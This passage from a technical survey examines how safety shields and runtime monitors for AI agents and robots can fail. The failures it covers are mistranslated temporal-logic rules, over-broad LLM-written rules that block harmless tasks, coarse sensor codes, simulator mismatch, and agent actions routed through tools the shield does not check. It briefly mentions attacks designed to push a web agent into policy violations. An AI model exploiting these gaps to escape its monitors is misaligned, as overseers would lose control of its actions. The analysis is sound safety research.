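| Policy document | Keep a safe distance | Everywhere, until someone defines "safe" |
| Language model | Stop suddenly when an obstacle is within 5 metres | Above about 7 m/s |

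The hand-set distance is the easiest to check, because anyone can read it and work out when it fails. The formula is more accurate, and temporal logic can also express deadlines and the order of events. But fewer people can read it, and a small mistake can change its meaning.

For example, Rodríguez and Sánchez assume that the slope changes by at most 2 units per step, up or down. Their robot stores the slope in five bits, and five-bit arithmetic wraps around, so 1 − 3 gives 30 instead of −2. An engineer who wrote the assumption as "next slope − slope ≤ 2" would accidentally rule out every decrease in slope, and the guarantee would no longer apply after the first decrease. Engineers can catch many such mistakes by testing the formula on short runs where they already know the right answer.

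#### Rules from documents

A policy document records what an organisation wants, but often in words that a program cannot check. In ShieldAgent, GPT-4o splits compound rules into simple ones and rewrites vague conditions as yes-or-no questions, and either step can change what a rule means.

ShieldAgent identified 90.1 percent of violated rules, but that figure measures extraction and checking together, so it does not show how many of the extracted rules were right. Chen and colleagues designed their attacks to make the web agent violate policies from the extracted set, so the test would probably not cover a requirement that the extraction missed. Each extracted policy does keep a reference to its source, so an expert can compare the two, though Chen and colleagues treat this review as optional.

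#### Rules from a language model

Wang and colleagues tested the rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for AgentSpec more directly. They gave o1 a description of each agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for the coding and household agents, a tenth of the risky cases. On the remaining cases, its rules stopped 589 of 675 instances of risky code (87.26 percent) and 215 of 225 household hazards (95.56 percent).

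The paper calls the household figure "precision", but the share of hazards that a rule stops is normally called recall. The paper also reports a "recall" of 70.96 percent. The researchers calculated it from harmless tasks, so it may be the share of those tasks that the rules let through. If so, the rules blocked about 29 percent of them.

Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One treated only the configuration files named in its examples as sensitive. Another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. Others were too broad, such as a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. The driving rules failed in three of eight scenarios. In two, o1 had not specified the right response to a traffic light, and in the third it had applied the speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, which may write better rules.

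### How well models translate English into logic

Newer models still make many mistakes when they translate English into temporal logic. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) reports a test built from 1,475 formulas, most of them random, each described in English in four ways. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 68.98 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 66.75 percent.

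Many of these formulas are more complicated than a typical safety rule, and the models did worse as complexity increased. But a safety rule also has to refer to things in the agent's environment. When the researchers replaced the abstract symbols with instructions for a robot that moves among coloured regions, Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 48.37 percent.

Synthesis found a controller for 97.27 percent of the correct translations that the software could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. At most 47 percent of the instructions could therefore have led to a controller that did what the instruction meant. A controller built from a wrong translation would also satisfy its formula, so the proof does not reveal the error.

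*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports better results, with near-perfect scores on most of its requirements. For one requirement, however, the models often wrote the if-then in the wrong direction. The same mistake in the robot's speed limit would turn "if the ground is slippery, the speed must be at most 3" into "if the speed is at most 3, the ground must be slippery":

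| Situation | Intended rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 12 on slippery ground | Violation | Allowed |
| Speed 2 on slippery ground | Allowed | Allowed |
| Standing still on flat ground | Allowed | Violation |

A shield for the reversed rule would let the robot run at full speed on slippery ground. It would also force a robot standing on flat ground to speed up to at least 4.

The reversed rule is a well-formed formula, so a grammar check would accept it. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 percent of the system's formulas were well formed but only 27.8 percent had the right meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for Mistral-7B, a small model, with 92.8 percent well formed and 38.5 percent correct.

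Restricting the vocabulary helps much more. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find a "bookbag" and deliver it to "shipping". A translator can get the order of the two actions right but fail to connect these words to the robot's own terms, "backpack" and "loading dock". GinSign first picks an action from the system's list and then considers only objects and places that fit that action. It got 95.5 percent of complete formulas right, 1.4 times the best earlier result.

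Users can also check the translation without reading any logic. Bayat and colleagues turn each formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before synthesis. They leave measuring the check's effect on the resulting controllers to future work. English wording can also be a weak point, since people had to rewrite 29.3 percent of the paraphrases that language models produced for their test.

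### Whether the shield has the facts right

A correct rule can still lead to a wrong decision if the shield applies it to wrong information. Rounding alone can cause this. For instance, Rodríguez and Sánchez's robot represents the distance to an obstacle as a whole number from 0 to 15.

The car in the earlier braking example could use a similar code, in which each level stands for 4 metres, so 5 means 20 metres. At 10 m/s, the car can safely drive on for another second only if the obstacle is at least 20 metres away. The obstacle is actually 18.5 metres away.

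| Rounding | Code | Shield's distance | Verdict on driving on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest level | 5 | 20 m | Accepts | After one second, 8.5 m remain; the car brakes and hits the obstacle at about 3.9 m/s |
| Down | 4 | 16 m | Rejects | The car brakes now and stops with 8.5 m to spare |

The remedy is to round in the cautious direction, down for distances and up for speeds. This causes some false alarms. At 15 m/s, the car can safely drive on at distances of 37.5 metres or more, but a shield that rounds down would treat 39 metres as 36 and brake.

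Rounding also affects the shield's forecast of the next step. With rounding down, code 5 covers distances from 20 to 24 metres. After another second at 10 m/s, the distance is between 10 and 14 metres, which is code 2 or code 3. A synthesis program that included only code 3 would miss a possible outcome. One that includes both must treat code 2 as 8 metres, the shortest distance it covers, so it would forbid driving on at code 5 even though the car would always have at least 10 metres left. Bayat and colleagues build their finite model under a formal condition that prevents missed outcomes, so a controller that works for the model also works for the continuous equations behind it. Finer codes would forbid fewer safe actions but make synthesis harder.

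Yes-or-no facts are even coarser than numbers. In the stove example from Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, the ProbGuard monitor records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the ten-minute limit has passed. A robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, so the monitor assigns them the same risk. A countdown like the one in the driving test would distinguish them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of facts.

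ReGuard reads the same text description of the scene as the language model it corrects. If the program that writes the description puts an obstacle on the left when it is on the right, the error can affect both. A shield with its own sensor could catch that error, but sensors can be wrong too. If a camera misclassifies snow as dry asphalt, the shield receives false information that no rounding rule can correct. Rodríguez and Sánchez name combining uncertain perception with formal guarantees as a next step.

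### Whether the simulator matches the world

If a simulator is built on the same assumption as the shield, no test in that simulator can reveal that the assumption is wrong. The shield of Rodríguez and Sánchez relies on the slope changing by at most 2 units per step. Their simulator generates slopes with the same limit, so their robots never encountered the larger changes for which this part of the guarantee no longer holds.

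For example, a robot might be barred from galloping on slopes above 8 and need two steps to change from a gallop to a trot. At slope 4, the shield can allow a gallop because the specification assumes the slope cannot pass 8 within the next two steps. This robot makes 50 decisions per second, but on a real one, the slope reading might jump from 4 to 12 in a single step at the foot of a ramp. The robot would then gallop on a steep slope until it could change gait. The engineer could allow for larger jumps in the specification, which would make the robot slower, or add a check that stops the robot when a reading breaks this assumption. Stopping would limit the harm but would come too late to restore the guarantee.

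All the experiments in *SafeTap* were simulated. The simulator is a Python program that imports only a numerical library and visualisation tools, so it does not use an established physics engine to model how feet grip and slip. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the work as a first step towards deployment. On hardware, they expect difficulties with mismatches between the codes and the real quantities, sensor noise, and the forces between the feet and the ground. They are now working with a physical robot.

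For a learned shield, a mismatch makes the safety values wrong. In the driving simulator of Pandya and colleagues, the car has a turning radius of 12 metres, so it must start turning at least 8.4 metres before an obstacle with a radius of 10 metres. If a wet road increased the turning radius to 15 metres, the car would need to start turning at least √(25² − 15²) − 10 = 10 metres before the obstacle. A shield trained in the original simulator could approve a turn that starts 9 metres away, and the car would hit the obstacle. Developers can vary the turning radius during training so that the shield learns to leave more room, but they have to guess the right range.

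Yang and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch entirely in simulation. Their controller, which used limits for dry roads, succeeded in only half of its runs on snow.

Monitors that learn from recorded runs also depend on how often each situation occurs. By default, ProbGuard samples the agent's starting conditions evenly, although real conditions may be far from even. It collects the runs before deployment and does not update them afterwards, so the probabilities it learns from them can go out of date.

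Researchers who test a shield on hardware or in a better simulator should therefore count separately how often the system breaks a rule and how often the new environment violates one of the shield's assumptions. If the assumptions often fail but the system rarely breaks a rule, the system has been lucky.

### Whether every action passes through the shield

A shield cannot stop an action that never reaches it. Kekatos and colleagues found that enforcement fails when the interface is incomplete or the evidence is unreliable.

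The robot of Rodríguez and Sánchez is a favorable case because every command must fit in a 17-bit string and the shield checks every string. It is harder to check everything a software agent does. AgentSpec checks a coding agent before it runs a program, but a single program can perform hundreds of operations. The rules search the program's text for dangerous operations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing data through the program would be more accurate. An agent may also have a tool that the shield doesn't check. If that tool can delete files, even a perfect rule against deletion in another tool does not protect them.

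Developers can reduce this risk by withholding passwords and file permissions from the agent and giving them only to the component that carries out approved actions. A tool that someone forgot to connect would then not work.

### How the approaches compare

The critics are right that both claims are conditional, but a formal shield's conditions are easier to check. An engineer can read its rules and assumptions and look for any that are false. A learned shield's assumptions are implicit in its simulator and training runs, so developers need tests to find errors such as the many dangerous actions that ReGuard's monitor accepts. This favors formal shields for hazards that people can describe precisely, but not for hazards that nobody thought to describe, which a learned shield might recognise if its failure margin covers the harm.

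| Approach | What a proof covers | What only tests can show | Assumption that carries the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis from formal rules | Every executed action obeys the rules, if the environment stays within the assumptions | Whether obeying the rules prevents harm, and how much useful work remains | The rules and coded sensor readings capture the real hazard |
| Rule checks at run time | Usually nothing about later steps | Missed violations, false alarms and completed tasks | Someone wrote a rule for each hazard, and it applies early enough |
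| Control with a vehicle model | The car keeps its minimum gap, if a permitted action always exists and the controller uses no slack | Collisions and progress in traffic | The model is right about grip, brakes and other vehicles |
| Learning from simulated outcomes, as in ReGuard | Nothing | Successes, failures and missed dangers | The simulator matches the world, and training covered the situations that arise |
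| Learning from recorded runs, as in ProbGuard | A limit on estimation error, with far more runs than the 30 per scenario in the tests | Warning times and false alarms | The chosen facts are sufficient, and future runs resemble the recorded ones |
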